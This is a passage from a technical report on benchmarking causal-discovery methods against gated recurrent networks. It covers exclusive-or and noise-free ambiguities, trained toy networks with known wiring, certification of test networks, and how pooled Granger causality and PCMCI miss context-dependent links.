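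Suppose k takes each value half the time, independently of x, and x is symmetric around zero. Raising x by 1 then raises y by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half, so the average effect and the correlation are both zero. Because x still influences y at every step, this is a harder test than the two-source switch, where a pooled fit gives each source a positive weight. A nonlinear test could still find the link, because a large x produces a large positive or negative y.

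Even that clue disappears if x can only be 1 or −1. Without noise, the output is 1 when x and k are equal and −1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or function, with −1 standing for true. Neither x nor k alone helps to predict y, but together they determine it.

Exclusive-or therefore violates adjacency faithfulness, the assumption that two directly linked variables remain dependent whatever else one conditions on. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists exclusive-or connections among the ways the assumption can fail, along with deterministic relations and paths that cancel each other out. A method that discards x because x alone is unrelated to y will miss the link, but one that tests x while conditioning on k will find it.

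If the experimenter does not record k and it takes a new random value at every step, no method that uses only recordings can detect the link in the binary version. The target y is then a series of fair coin flips, unrelated to x at any lag. If k keeps its value for many steps, the product of x and the next y stays constant over those steps, which makes the link detectable again.

If the two values of k are not equally frequent, a plain correlation test can detect the link between x and y. For example, if k is 1 at 60% of steps, x and y have a correlation of 0.2 in the noise-free binary version, which the test would detect in a few hundred steps.

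### Why some noise-free networks cannot be recovered

Most artificial networks are deterministic: given the same input and starting state, they always do the same thing. This can make their wiring impossible to recover from recordings, even without a gate. Take a relay in which m copies x and y copies m:

m(t+1) = x(t), y(t+1) = m(t) + ε(t+1)

The value of m one step ago always equals the value of x two steps ago, so the data fit "m influences y at lag 1" and "x influences y directly at lag 2" equally well. No method can distinguish these using recordings, however much data it has. Noise in y does not help, because it leaves the two lagged series identical.

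Standard methods may choose neither of the two answers. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, work through the same chain with the PC algorithm. Given x, m adds no information about y, and given m, x adds none either, so the algorithm removes both links to y. This leaves y with no inferred causes, although x determines everything about it except the noise.

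*Factored space models* (2024) gives a more general reason. The target depends on the two candidate causes together but is independent of each one given the other, and in general no causal graph implies exactly that combination of dependence and independence.

One way to handle the problem is to report the tie. As *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) recounts, Lemeire and colleagues called two variables information equivalent when knowing one is as good as knowing the other for predicting a third. They added tests for this to the PC algorithm. For a noise-free relay, "m at lag 1 or x at lag 2" is the best answer recordings allow, and a fair scoring rule would give it full credit.

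Intervention distinguishes m from x, because setting m by hand changes the next value of y without changing x. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) argues that only interventional data can identify deterministic variables. Such data may still not be enough in practice, since the paper's method produced many false links and missed some true ones on graphs where most variables were deterministic.

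In the hand-built networks in this section, different sets of units and lags often explain a target equally well. Without noise, the sources a and b and the context c determine the switch's two gate units, so the target's causes could equally be the gate units at lag 1 or a, b and c at lag 2. The same problem arises in a fully recorded delay line, where each successive unit repeats the first unit's signal at a longer lag.

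### What injected noise changes

Adding independent noise to m breaks the tie, because m then varies in ways that x does not, and those variations reach y. A little noise is enough if the recording is long. Suppose x has a variance of 1 and the noise in y has a variance of 0.25, as in the switch. If the noise in m has a variance of 0.01, a regression that already includes x needs about 200 steps to have an 80% chance of detecting m at the 5% level. If the noise variance is 0.0001, it needs about 20,000 steps. Near-ties can also arise naturally. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes them as likely between neighbouring points on a climate grid, which are almost indistinguishable.

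The noise has to be added to the units themselves. Jarne and Laje trained their networks on inputs with noise equal to 10% of the pulse height, but input noise would not help with the relay because m would copy it along with the signal. Biswas and Shlizerman drove each of their four simulated neurons with its own random current, which avoids this problem.

Injecting noise also changes the network under test. A latch accumulates noise for as long as it holds a value. With a noise variance of 0.01 per step and a write probability of 0.1, the stored value is 10 steps old on average, so it carries noise with an average variance of 0.1, a tenth of the variance of an input with variance 1. Rounding the latch to the nearest permitted value at each step would prevent this drift, but it would also erase the independent variation that breaks ties.

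The effect of noise also depends on where it enters the gate. Noise added to the input of a closed ReLU mostly disappears because the total input usually stays below zero. It can still let some signal through when the source is close to M. Noise added after the ReLU always reaches the target. The gate unit then varies even when the gate is closed, so the link from g1 to y becomes visible in both contexts and the descriptive graph gains an arrow.

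A result from the noisy network may therefore not hold for the noise-free one. An experimenter should run several noise levels, check at each that the network still does its task, and recompute the answer key. If the recovered graph stays the same as the noise shrinks, down to the level where the recording is too short to separate the near-copies, it probably applies to the original network too.

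### What to vary and what to use as controls

A method may do well on one version of the switch and fail on another, so a test suite needs to vary the properties most likely to matter:

| Property | Starting value | Values to try | Why it matters in the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time a's gate is open | 50% | 10%, 90% | A pooled linear fit gives a a weight equal to this share |
| Dwell time | 1 step | 10, 1,000 steps | At 1,000 steps, a recording of 10,000 has only ten stretches of constant context |
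| Extra lag of the context | 0 steps | 1, 5 steps | Grouping the data by the context at the source's step puts some steps in the wrong group |
| Correlation between a and b | 0 | 0.5, 0.9 | Higher correlation makes it harder to tell which source the target copied |
| Units recorded | All | Without g1 and g2; without c | The links, lags and visible contexts in the answer key change |

The experimenter can easily add the extra lag by passing the context through one or more relay units before it reaches the gates. The lag's effect depends on the dwell time, the number of steps each context lasts, because misaligned labels do little harm when the context rarely changes. Varying each property separately would miss this, so the experimenter should test every combination of lag and dwell time. Testing every combination of all five properties at three values each would take 243 networks, before repeats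 with different random seeds.

With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of a − b falls from 2 to 0.2, which is less than the noise variance of 0.25. b also predicts y well even when its gate is closed, because it resembles a. *KOSS* (2025) made selective copying harder in a similar way, by adding distractors that look like the symbols to be copied but carry no relevant information. At the highest level of interference, the paper's own model was correct 79.2% of the time, while Mamba, the network from Gu and Dao's paper, fell to 13.5%. These figures measure how well trained models do the task, but they suggest that resemblance between relevant and irrelevant signals is worth including in a test of causal discovery.

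Two controls help show whether a method's errors and successes are related to the gates. The first freezes the gates open by removing the context's weights and the bias of −M. The target then receives a + b plus noise, and each source has the same weight and noise as it had when its own gate was open. A method that cannot find both links here has a problem unrelated to switching.

The other control is to shuffle the context labels while leaving the rest of the recording unchanged. For a method that uses the labels, both groups of data then contain the same mixture of contexts, so the two graphs should agree. If links still appear to open and close with the context, those differences come from chance or from the method itself. When contexts last many steps, the experimenter should shuffle whole stretches instead of single steps. Otherwise the labels also lose their persistence, and that change,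 rather than the broken connection between the context and the gates, might alter the method's results.

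## Trained toy networks and what is known about their wiring

In a hand-built switch, each unit has a single function. This is rare in trained networks, because training usually spreads each signal over many units and most units end up carrying a mixture of signals. A method that recovers links between single-function units may fail on mixtures, so a realistic test suite needs trained networks too. However, training specifies only what a network should output, leaving open how it computes that output, including where its gates are.

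### The 3-bit flip-flop

A much-studied task combines three one-bit flip-flops, whose outputs are each set high or low by the latest pulse on their own input. Jarne (2021), in *What you need to know to train recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 400 tanh units on this task, using more than 15,000 noisy pulse sequences. Each target output changed 20 steps after its pulse.

Three bits have eight combinations, and the trained network settles into a different steady pattern of activity for each. These patterns are stable fixed points, meaning that the update leaves them unchanged and the network returns to them after a small push. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the usual way to find them, which is to search for states h that minimise

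q(h) = ½ ‖F(h) − h‖²

where F is the network's update with the input held constant. The search typically starts from states the network visited while doing the task. Researchers then replace the update near each fixed point with its Jacobian and study the resulting linear system, as *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes.

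The eight states form the corners of a cube when plotted along the three directions in which activity varies most. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) also found fixed points that are unstable in one, two or three directions and steer the activity towards the correct corner after a pulse. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) shows that a network of k neurons storing k bits can have up to 3ᵏ fixed points, of which 2ᵏ are stable. For three bits the maximum is 27, which matches a cube's 8 corners, 12 edges, 6 faces and centre.

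In *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023), every network whose validation error fell below 0.01 had the eight stable states. These states describe the network as a whole and reveal little about the links between units. When Jarne plotted the 160,000 recurrent weights of one network, the only clear feature was that most were close to zero. The cube formed by the eight states was also rotated differently in each of four trained networks, so we cannot infer what a unit does in one network from what the corresponding unit does in another.

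The task does guarantee one kind of gated influence, from each input to its output. A positive pulse has a lasting effect only if the stored bit is low, since a high bit stays high anyway. The stored bit is therefore a context, and it is endogenous because earlier pulses set it.

As with the hand-built latch, the lags depend on how often pulses arrive, which varies between versions of the task. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* used an average of 0.04 pulses per input per step. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used 64 tanh units and inputs that each switch with probability 0.3.

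### Choosing which evidence to use

The context-dependent decision task of Mante and colleagues is closer to the two-source switch. Monkeys saw a field of moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The recurrent network trained on the same task receives two noisy streams of evidence, one for motion and one for colour, plus inputs that indicate the context. Its target output is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the relevant evidence over the whole trial, so it has to add up one stream and ignore the other.

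Reverse engineering showed that the trained network lets both streams in under either context, rather than blocking the irrelevant one at the input. It stores the running total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. The context changes the recurrent dynamics so that relevant evidence moves the state along this line, while the effect of irrelevant evidence decays. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, describe this as a previously unknown selection mechanism that was consistent with the monkey data.

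A simplified version with three variables shows what this means for lagged influence:

m(t+1) = motion(t)

q(t+1) = colour(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + c m(t) + (1 − c) q(t)

Here x is the running total, and c is 1 when motion matters and 0 when colour matters. The motion input influences m at lag 1 in both contexts, but it influences x at lag 2 only when c is 1. Testing only lag 1 from the inputs would therefore miss the gating.

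In a trained network, m, q and x are patterns of activity across many units. Suppose 100 units each carry a random mixture of the three, with the patterns at right angles and of equal length. A typical entry of the 100-by-100 Jacobian is then about 0.014. Switching the context changes a typical entry by about the same amount, so the effect of the two gates is spread across all 10,000 entries. Even if the source units varied independently with variance 1, a regression with the switch's noise level would need about 10,000 steps to have an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.014 at the 5% level.

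The experimenter therefore has to decide whether the answer key describes units or patterns. A key for patterns is shorter and easier to interpret, but a method that receives only unit activity must first find the patterns, and a poor score could result from failing to find them.

### The same task with different mechanisms

Networks trained on the same task can also solve it in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 gated recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report the running parity of a binary sequence, which is whether the number of 1s is odd after each bit. This task needs a gate because a 1 must flip the stored answer and a 0 must leave it unchanged. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy on sequences of six bits.

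He and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of units that carries the parity. The network read a three-bit "base" sequence and, separately, a three-bit "donor" sequence. He and colleagues replaced the values of some hidden units in the base run with those from the donor run, then had the network read a three-bit continuation. The swap succeeded if the final answer matched the parity of the donor and continuation bits together. The researchers computed the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of base, donor and continuation.

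The smallest set of units sufficient for a success rate above 90% had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Perfect accuracy therefore does not even determine how many units hold the relevant variable.

The 90% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because half of the 512 combinations have a base and donor with the same parity, and doing nothing succeeds there. If all those cases succeed, a score of 90% requires success in only 80% of the cases where the parity differs. The counts also depend on the threshold. In one network, the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three between two training checkpoints because the best three-unit set crossed the threshold. A sufficient set also doesn't determine the wiring, since two networks can both store parity in three units and connect those units differently.

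*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* seems to suggest the opposite, reporting that networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Both can be true, because an arrangement of fixed points does not determine which units produce it. A network with discrete states also need not have a fixed point for each one. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to imitate processes that jump randomly between hidden states. Without input, activity fell to a single fixed point, so counting fixed points would not have revealed the states. With random input, activity circulated along closed loops, lingering in some regions and moving quickly between them. The experimenters confirmed by intervention that a small group of "kick neurons" started these moves.

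### When different wiring gives the same activity

Even recordings of every unit may not determine the weights. If two units always have the same value and both feed a third, incoming weights of 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 3 and −2 have the same effect, which is the same ambiguity as in the noise-free relay. Trained networks can have this problem even when no two units always match, because their activity often lies mostly within a few dimensions. If the activity of 400 units stayed exactly within three dimensions, recordings would determine only three combinations of each unit's 400 incoming weights.

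Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analyse linear networks whose recurrent weight matrix is the product of two vectors. Four numbers, each an overlap between two of the network's weight vectors, fully determine the input-output behaviour, and six other numbers have no effect on it. Ger and Barak built two networks that matched on the first four numbers and differed in the other six. These networks had the same reduced activity and the same output, and adding noise to the input did not make them differ. Their outputs diverged only when training resumed, because the six other numbers affect how training changes the weights.

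As with the relay, adding independent noise to each unit should help in many of these cases. Here it would do so by pushing activity into directions that the task never uses. Song and colleagues include such noise during training, so networks trained their way already work under it.

*Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that when input is constant, a change in the input weights can be offset by a change in the units' biases. A context cue is often constant for a whole trial, so an analyst has to compare contexts to tell the cue's effect from a bias.

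Hidden units can matter to a network even when recordings can't distinguish their individual effects. He and colleagues studied small networks of noisy parity units in which several units went unrecorded. Recordings of any length depended only on the product of those units' reliabilities, so one reliable unit and one unreliable unit looked the same as two moderately reliable ones. Setting a single hidden unit by hand once was enough to distinguish these cases. The ground truth for a trained test network should therefore come from interventions with access to every unit, even if the method being tested receives only recordings.

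### Constraining the wiring during training

The simplest way to reduce uncertainty about a trained network's wiring is to forbid some connections before training. Song and colleagues multiply the trainable weights by a mask of ones and zeros, then add a matrix of fixed weights that training cannot change. A zero in the mask permanently removes a connection unless the fixed matrix supplies one.

A mask guarantees that the connections it excludes are absent, but a permitted connection may still end up with a weight near zero, and the mask does not show when a connection is active. The right mask, combined with good performance, can still show where a gate must be. Suppose one group of units receives only a and c, another receives only b and c, the groups are not connected to each other, and the output adds their contributions. The output then has the form f(a, c) + g(b, c). To perform the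 two-source switch perfectly, it must equal b whenever c is 0, whatever the value of a. So f(a, 0) cannot depend on a, and the gate on a must lie within the first group or in how its contributions combine.

If that group has a single unit, the unit must stop passing on a when c is 0. With several units, two of them could instead keep responding to a with opposite signs, so that their contributions cancel at the output. The links from a to those units would then be open in both contexts. The experimenter has to check for this cancellation directly.

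ReLU units make the check easier. Song and colleagues explain that a ReLU network acts at each moment like a linear network containing only the outgoing connections of its active units. The experimenter can therefore list the locally open links at any step by noting which units are active. Larger interventions still require separate runs because they can activate a silent unit.

### Training a network to match a known circuit

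A more ambitious approach trains the network to respond to interventions as a known circuit would. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained this way. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, process a sequence through layers of attention heads, which move information between positions, and small feed-forward blocks. For 85 of them, the known circuit came from a short program, such as one that reverses a sequence. A compiler called Tracr turns these programs into transformers with known but very unnatural weights.

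Training starts by assigning each part of the compiled circuit to a component of the new network, leaving some components unassigned. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose two inputs and one part of the circuit. In both networks, replace that part's activity on the first input with its activity on the second. Penalise the new network if its output differs from the compiled network's output.
2. Make the same kind of swap in an unassigned component of the new network. Penalise the new network if the output is no longer the correct answer to the first input.
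3. Run the new network without any intervention and penalise wrong answers.

Gupta and colleagues added the second step to an earlier method. Without it, unassigned components affected the output even when the assigned ones behaved correctly. The team trained the 16 main models until they passed both kinds of swap test every time on validation data. In a later batch of 69 models, each training step swapped a random selection of unassigned components together. This discourages backup components, which take over only when another component fails.

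The resulting networks look much more like ordinary trained ones than the compiled networks do. On one task, their weight distribution diverged from that of an ordinary network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version. Gupta and colleagues also ran a circuit-finding method on all three types of network, disabled the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy at a range of cut-offs. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracy of their networks correlated at 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled ones. This is encouraging evidence of realism, but it covers few tasks, and each network runs only one small program.

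The known circuit is also less certain than the perfect swap scores suggest. Some unassigned components had large effects when the experimenters set them to zero instead of swapping in values from another input. Fixing all the unassigned components at their averages at once left accuracy between 63% and 100% on classification tasks. On one numerical task, accuracy fell to zero, although 84% of the answers were still within 0.25 of the original. These effects may occur because setting many components to unusual values puts the network into states it never normally reaches. Even so, the circuit is known only for the kind of intervention used in training.

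Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores, and suggested this as one reason some gradient-based methods did poorly. A recurrent network trained the same way might have a misleadingly small Jacobian, which would matter for any method based on derivatives.

The same procedure could work for a recurrent switch. The hand-built version would serve as the known circuit, with a group of trained units assigned to each gate unit and swaps made at every time step in both contexts. Because the penalties apply only to the final output, they would not penalize a link between two units if its effects cancelled before reaching the output. A causal-discovery method would still be right to report that link. The experimenter could add penalties on the intermediate units or measure those links afterwards.

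### Known data, unknown network

Another shortcut is to train a network on data from a known process and use that process as the ground truth. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested how far this works. The data came from a process with four hidden states that produced one of six symbols at each step and then moved to another state with known probabilities. The symbols gave strong clues to the state in the easy version and weaker clues in the medium and hard versions. Five small two-layer transformers per version learned to predict the next symbol, and all 15 came within about 0.02 natural-log units per symbol of the best possible prediction.

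X then sorted each network's activity into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states on one set of sequences, and counted the transitions between them on another. The table shows how far these transition probabilities were from the true ones, with zero meaning a perfect match:

| Clues to the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
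| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, clustering recovered the transitions almost as well from the untrained network as from the trained one. Each symbol strongly indicates the state in that version, so even random weights preserve enough of the input for clustering to work. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. In the hard version, the clusters were no better than shuffled labels, although the trained network predicted nearly as well as possible.

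Interventions gave a similar ranking. X replaced a network's activity with activity from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. If a network uses the distinction between clusters, activity from a different cluster should change its prediction more. The extra change was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. So the networks trained on the easy version used the information that distinguishes the clusters, but the recovered transitions are not evidence that they had learned it.

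For gated networks, the hidden state corresponds to the context. A network trained on data that switch between two rules may predict well without any unit or pattern that tracks the rule, and finding the rule in its activity does not show that a gate uses it. Knowing how the data were generated therefore does not establish how the network is wired. With only five runs per version and one small architecture, the exact numbers may not generalise, but the untrained control takes little enough computation to include in any test.

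### Certifying a trained network as a test case

No published procedure certifies a trained recurrent network as a test case for context-dependent lagged influence, but the studies above supply most of the parts. One workable version has seven steps:

1. State the claim in advance. It should name the units or patterns, the lag of each link, the contexts in which it is open, the size of the intervention, and the smallest effect that counts.
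2. Train several networks from different random starting weights, with independent noise in every unit, and check accuracy separately in each context. If one context covers 90% of the data, a network can fail completely in the other and still score 90%.
3. Measure every link in every context by changing one unit and rerunning the network with the same noise. For a 64-unit flip-flop, two changes to each unit from 100 starting points in each of the eight memory states take 102,400 short runs, which is quick on an ordinary computer.
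4. Test the gate itself. In the switch, run the network with c at 1 and replace only the supposed gate units' values with those from a run with c at 0 and the same sources. The influence of a should disappear and that of b should appear. Swapping random groups of other units, while holding the gate units and the sources fixed, should leave the gate's setting unchanged.
5. Repeat the tests with another kind of intervention, such as fixing units at their average for that context. If the results differ, either restrict the key to one kind of intervention or reject the network.
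6. Confirm the claim on fresh interventions. When He and colleagues simulated testing every candidate set 32 times and accepting a claim if any set passed, false claims got through at least 87% of the time in networks where all the sets fell short. For a single link chosen beforehand, 29 successes in 29 random trials are enough to show a success rate above 90% with 95% confidence. For 20 combinations of link and context, a simple correction for multiple tests raises this to 57 successes each.
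7. Fix the answer key before running any causal-discovery method, and run each method on the untrained network as well, with a key measured in the same way. Report how many trained networks failed certification, because those that pass probably have cleaner gates than typical trained networks, which would make the methods look better than they are.

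## What methods that assume one fixed graph recover

Most causal-discovery methods estimate a single set of influences that holds throughout a recording. On a gated network, such a method can at best return the union graph, and it often does worse. The two-source switch is simple enough that we can work out what several common methods would return.

### A pooled linear fit

A pooled fit uses all time steps, regardless of context. In the switch, y(t+1) = c(t) a(t) + (1 − c(t)) b(t) + ε(t+1), a linear regression over all steps weights a and b at 0.5 each and c at zero. Apart from noise, its prediction is off by half the difference between a and b, with a sign that depends on the context. This error has a variance of 0.5 and the noise adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The target's variance is 1.25, so the regression has an R² of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for a regression within one context.

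Granger causality compares the error variances with and without a source:

| Steps used | Error variance without a | Error variance with a | Granger causality from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.75 | ln(1/0.75) = 0.29 |
| Gate for a open | 1.25 | 0.25 | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| Gate for a closed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The pooled value differs from 0.80, the average of the other two. It is still easy to detect, and 100 steps would almost always be enough. So a pooled Granger analysis finds the links from a and b but misses the one from c.

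The switch also has the same variances and correlations as a network with no gate in which the target always receives half of a plus half of b, with a noise variance of 0.75. Any method that uses only variances and correlations, including PCMCI with partial correlations, gives the same answer for both networks, however long the recording.

Transfer entropy can do better, but only if it conditions on the other sources. Without this conditioning, c has a transfer entropy of zero because y has the same distribution in both contexts. The value for c is about 0.33 nats given a and b, and the value for a is 0.40 nats given b and c. A good estimate would therefore find all three links. But the 0.40 does not show that the value for a is 0.80 with the gate open and zero with it closed, because it averages the two.

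### Replacing the regression with a neural network

An additive neural model gives each source its own small network and adds the outputs, so its prediction has the form f(a) + g(b) + h(c). It does no better than the linear fit. Because the sources are independent, the best f(a) is the average of y at each value of a, which is a/2, and the best g(b) is likewise b/2. The average of y is zero in both contexts, so the best h(c) is zero and the error variance stays at 0.75.

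A network that mixes its inputs in a hidden layer can learn the product of context and source. *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality* (Sultan and Ombao, 2025) describes two ways to extract a graph from such networks. The established method trains a separate network for each target and penalises the first-layer weights, so that the weights from unhelpful sources shrink to zero. Sultan and Ombao instead train one joint network to predict every series, then remove one source's past from the input and check whether the error for each target rises.

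Suppose the joint network has learned the switch exactly, so its error variance is 0.25. Setting a to zero raises the error to 1.25 when c is 1 and leaves it unchanged when c is 0, for an average of 0.75. Setting c to zero makes the network copy b at every step, which raises the average error to 1.25. The method would find all three links, but the size of the effect for c depends on how the experimenter codes the contexts. If the codes are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, zero lies midway between them, and a network that interpolates evenly would predict the average of a and b, with an error of 0.75.

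The output is still a union graph, a table with one yes or no for each pair of series. The network has learned when each source matters, but averaging the error over all steps discards that information.

In Sultan and Ombao's own simulations, each source contributes separately and the contributions add up, so the simulations do not test this, and an additive model could in principle have done as well as their method. With 1,000 steps and three data sets for each structure, the method ranked every true link above every false one when one series drove two others or two drove one. For a chain of three series, it scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

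### Opposite influences that cancel

For the sign-flipping gate, y(t+1) = k(t) x(t) + ε(t+1), linear and additive fits detect no influence of x on y if k is 1 and −1 equally often. With the variances used for the switch, Granger causality from x to y is 1.61 within each context but zero over the whole recording. If k is 1 at 60% of steps, the value over the whole recording is still only 0.03.

An ordinary regression test at the 5% level would still report a link in about 22% of long recordings when x is normally distributed. The test assumes that errors are equally large at every step, but here they are larger when x is far from zero. The sign of the reported influence would be random. Squaring both series reveals the link more reliably, because x² and the next value of y² have a correlation of 0.8.

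Squaring does not help with exclusive-or, where x can only be 1 or −1, so x² is constant. A joint neural network could still learn the rule, but PCMCI would usually miss it because of the order of its tests.

### How PCMCI can discard a true cause

PCMCI, the method introduced by Runge and colleagues, works in two stages:

1. For each target, start with every recorded past value, up to the maximum lag, as a candidate cause. Test each candidate against the target on its own and drop any that look independent. Retest the survivors while conditioning on the strongest other candidate, then on the two strongest, and so on.
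2. Test the link between a source and a target while conditioning on the surviving candidates of both.

In the exclusive-or network, PCMCI drops both x and k in the first round, so it never tests x given k. A more flexible independence test would not prevent this, because x and y are independent without conditioning on k.

Published descriptions differ on which pairs of variables the second stage tests. According to *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024), it tests every pair. According to *Sensor data-driven analysis for identification of causal relationships* (2023), it tests only the links that remain after the first stage. The method normally fails on exclusive-or either way, because the test between x and y no longer conditions on k.

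In the two-source switch, the first stage keeps a and b but drops c, which is unrelated to y on its own. If the second stage tests every pair, it tests c while conditioning on a and b, and a nonlinear test can then recover the link from c to y. If it tests only the pairs the first stage kept, it misses that link.

PCMCI could also find the exclusive-or links by chance. With a lenient first-stage threshold of 20%, an apparently irrelevant candidate survives that stage about one time in five. If k survives and the second stage tests every pair, a nonlinear test can detect x. The link would then appear in at most about a fifth of recordings, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a false positive. If the second stage tests only survivors, both x and k must survive, which happens about 4% of the time.

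Conditioning on the entire recorded past would avoid the problem, because every test of x would then condition on k. But PCMCI is designed to avoid such large sets of conditions, and the step that reduces them causes it to miss exclusive-or relationships. This does not contradict the method's guarantees, since Saggioro and colleagues list faithfulness among its assumptions and exclusive-or violates it.

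### A gate that is rarely open

A pooled analysis can also miss an ordinary influence if its gate seldom opens. For example, suppose a single source a drives y through y(t+1) = c(t) a(t) + ε(t+1), where a has variance 1, ε has variance 0.25, and the gate c is open at 5% of steps. The pooled weight on a is then 0.05. The strength of the test can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of steps by the variance that a explains and dividing by the variance left over. For 1,000 pooled steps this is 1,000 × 0.0025 / 0.2975, or about 8. For only the 50 steps with the gate open, it is 50 × 1 / 0.25 = 200.

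Including the other 950 steps therefore makes the test about 24 times weaker. At a strength of 8, the test still has about an 80% chance of detecting one link at the 5% level. But a network of 100 units has 10,000 possible links at lag 1, and a simple correction for that many tests reduces the chance to roughly 10%. Splitting the data by context, or using a method such as Regime-PCMCI that infers the contexts from the data, can avoid this loss of strength.

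The same thing happens with recordings of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons emit. *Circumstantial evidence and explanatory models for synapses in large-scale spike recordings* (2023) estimates that the smallest reliably detectable change in a target's firing probability is about 1.4/√N, where N is the number of spikes from the source. Suppose the source raises that probability by 20 percentage points, but only while the gate is open, and the gate is open for 5% of the source's spikes. The pooled effect is 1 percentage point, and detecting it takes about 19,600 spikes. An analyst who knew the context would need only 49 open-gate spikes, or about 980 spikes in total.

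The table compares all these cases. In each, the noise variance is 0.25 and the joint network has learned the rule exactly, so its error is 0.25 when it has every source.

| Influence on y | Pooled Granger causality, linear or additive | Joint network's error without the source |
|---|---|---|
| a in the two-source switch | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| c in the two-source switch, coded 0 or 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| x with its sign flipped half the time | 0 | 1.25 |
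| x with its sign flipped 40% of the time | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| x in exclusive-or | 0 | 1.25 |
| a with its gate open 5% of the time | 0.008 | 0.30 |

The last column is a best case, because a real network has to learn the rule from data. With the rarely open gate, it would have only 50 useful examples in every 1,000 steps.

### Tests on a four-neuron network

Tests on simulated networks have mostly used fixed wiring, so they show how well these methods handle recurrence and nonlinearity, but not gates. Biswas and Shlizerman repeated their comparison on a four-neuron recurrent network with a new method, time-aware PC. It treats each neuron's past values as separate variables, runs the PC algorithm on many random stretches of the recording, and keeps the links that appear repeatedly. Time-aware PC found 77.3% of the true links, while ordinary PC found 33.3%.

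Much of this advantage comes from the neurons' links to themselves, which ordinary PC and Granger causality left out. Two other true links run from the first and second neurons to the third. Ordinary PC found both in every simulation. Time-aware PC found the first link in 88% of simulations and the second in 76%, and Granger causality found them in 52% and 48%.

None of the methods appears to have found the link from the third neuron to the fourth. The settings that Biswas and Shlizerman gave for the earlier version of the comparison suggest why. The third neuron receives two strong inputs and settles at around 15. If the activation function is the usual logistic curve, its slope there is less than one in a million, so the third neuron's fluctuations barely reach the fourth throughout the recording. The answer key still includes the link because its weight is large.

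Time-aware PC also removes any link whose weight is less than a tenth of the largest. If the network also contained a permanently open link with a weight of 1, this rule would remove the rarely open gate, whose pooled weight is 0.05, however long the recording was.

No single method is best on all data, either. Biswas and Shlizerman also scored methods on two public data sets by their true-positive rate minus their false-positive rate, in percentage points. On river-flow records, ordinary PC scored 60 and PCMCI scored 45. On simulated chaotic maps, PC scored 19 and PCMCI scored 86.

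### Different links on correct and error trials

*Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity* (Asadpour and Wong-Lin, 2024) reports a larger test, which uses a model of a brain circuit choosing between left and right. Two units accumulate evidence for the two options, two trigger the matching movements, one inhibits, and one tracks uncertainty. The network has several stable states, so it can settle on either answer. The abstract describes the network as trained, but the methods section describes an earlier model specified by hand and doesn't mention training.

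Asadpour and Wong-Lin ran 2,000 trials at each level of difficulty, and right was the correct answer in every trial. They measured Granger causality between pairs of units, conditioning on the other units. They used short sliding windows because the network's behaviour changes during a trial, and they analysed correct and error trials separately.

The recovered links differed between correct and error trials. Around the time of the decision, links from the right-evidence unit to the left-evidence unit and to the right-movement unit appeared only on correct trials. A link from the inhibitory unit to the left-evidence unit appeared only on error trials. The combined results included most of the original links and some spurious ones. The spurious links mostly followed chains of real links, and Asadpour and Wong-Lin attribute the missing links to low activity. They do not report a hit rate or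 a false-alarm rate.

These results came from 100-millisecond windows in the hardest trials, where the evidence for the two options differed by less than 4%. For activity aligned to the start of the stimulus, easier trials and longer windows did not reveal the same links. The data preparation may also have caused some errors. Asadpour and Wong-Lin averaged activity over 50 milliseconds and moved the average forward in 5-millisecond steps, so neighbouring points share 90% of their raw data. That blurs the timing that Granger causality depends on.

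The wiring was the same on correct and error trials, so a link that appears under only one condition is not necessarily gated. The units involved may have been too quiet in the other condition for the link to be detected. Splitting trials by outcome, like splitting by any endogenous context, can also create false links, because the units' own activity determines the outcome.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

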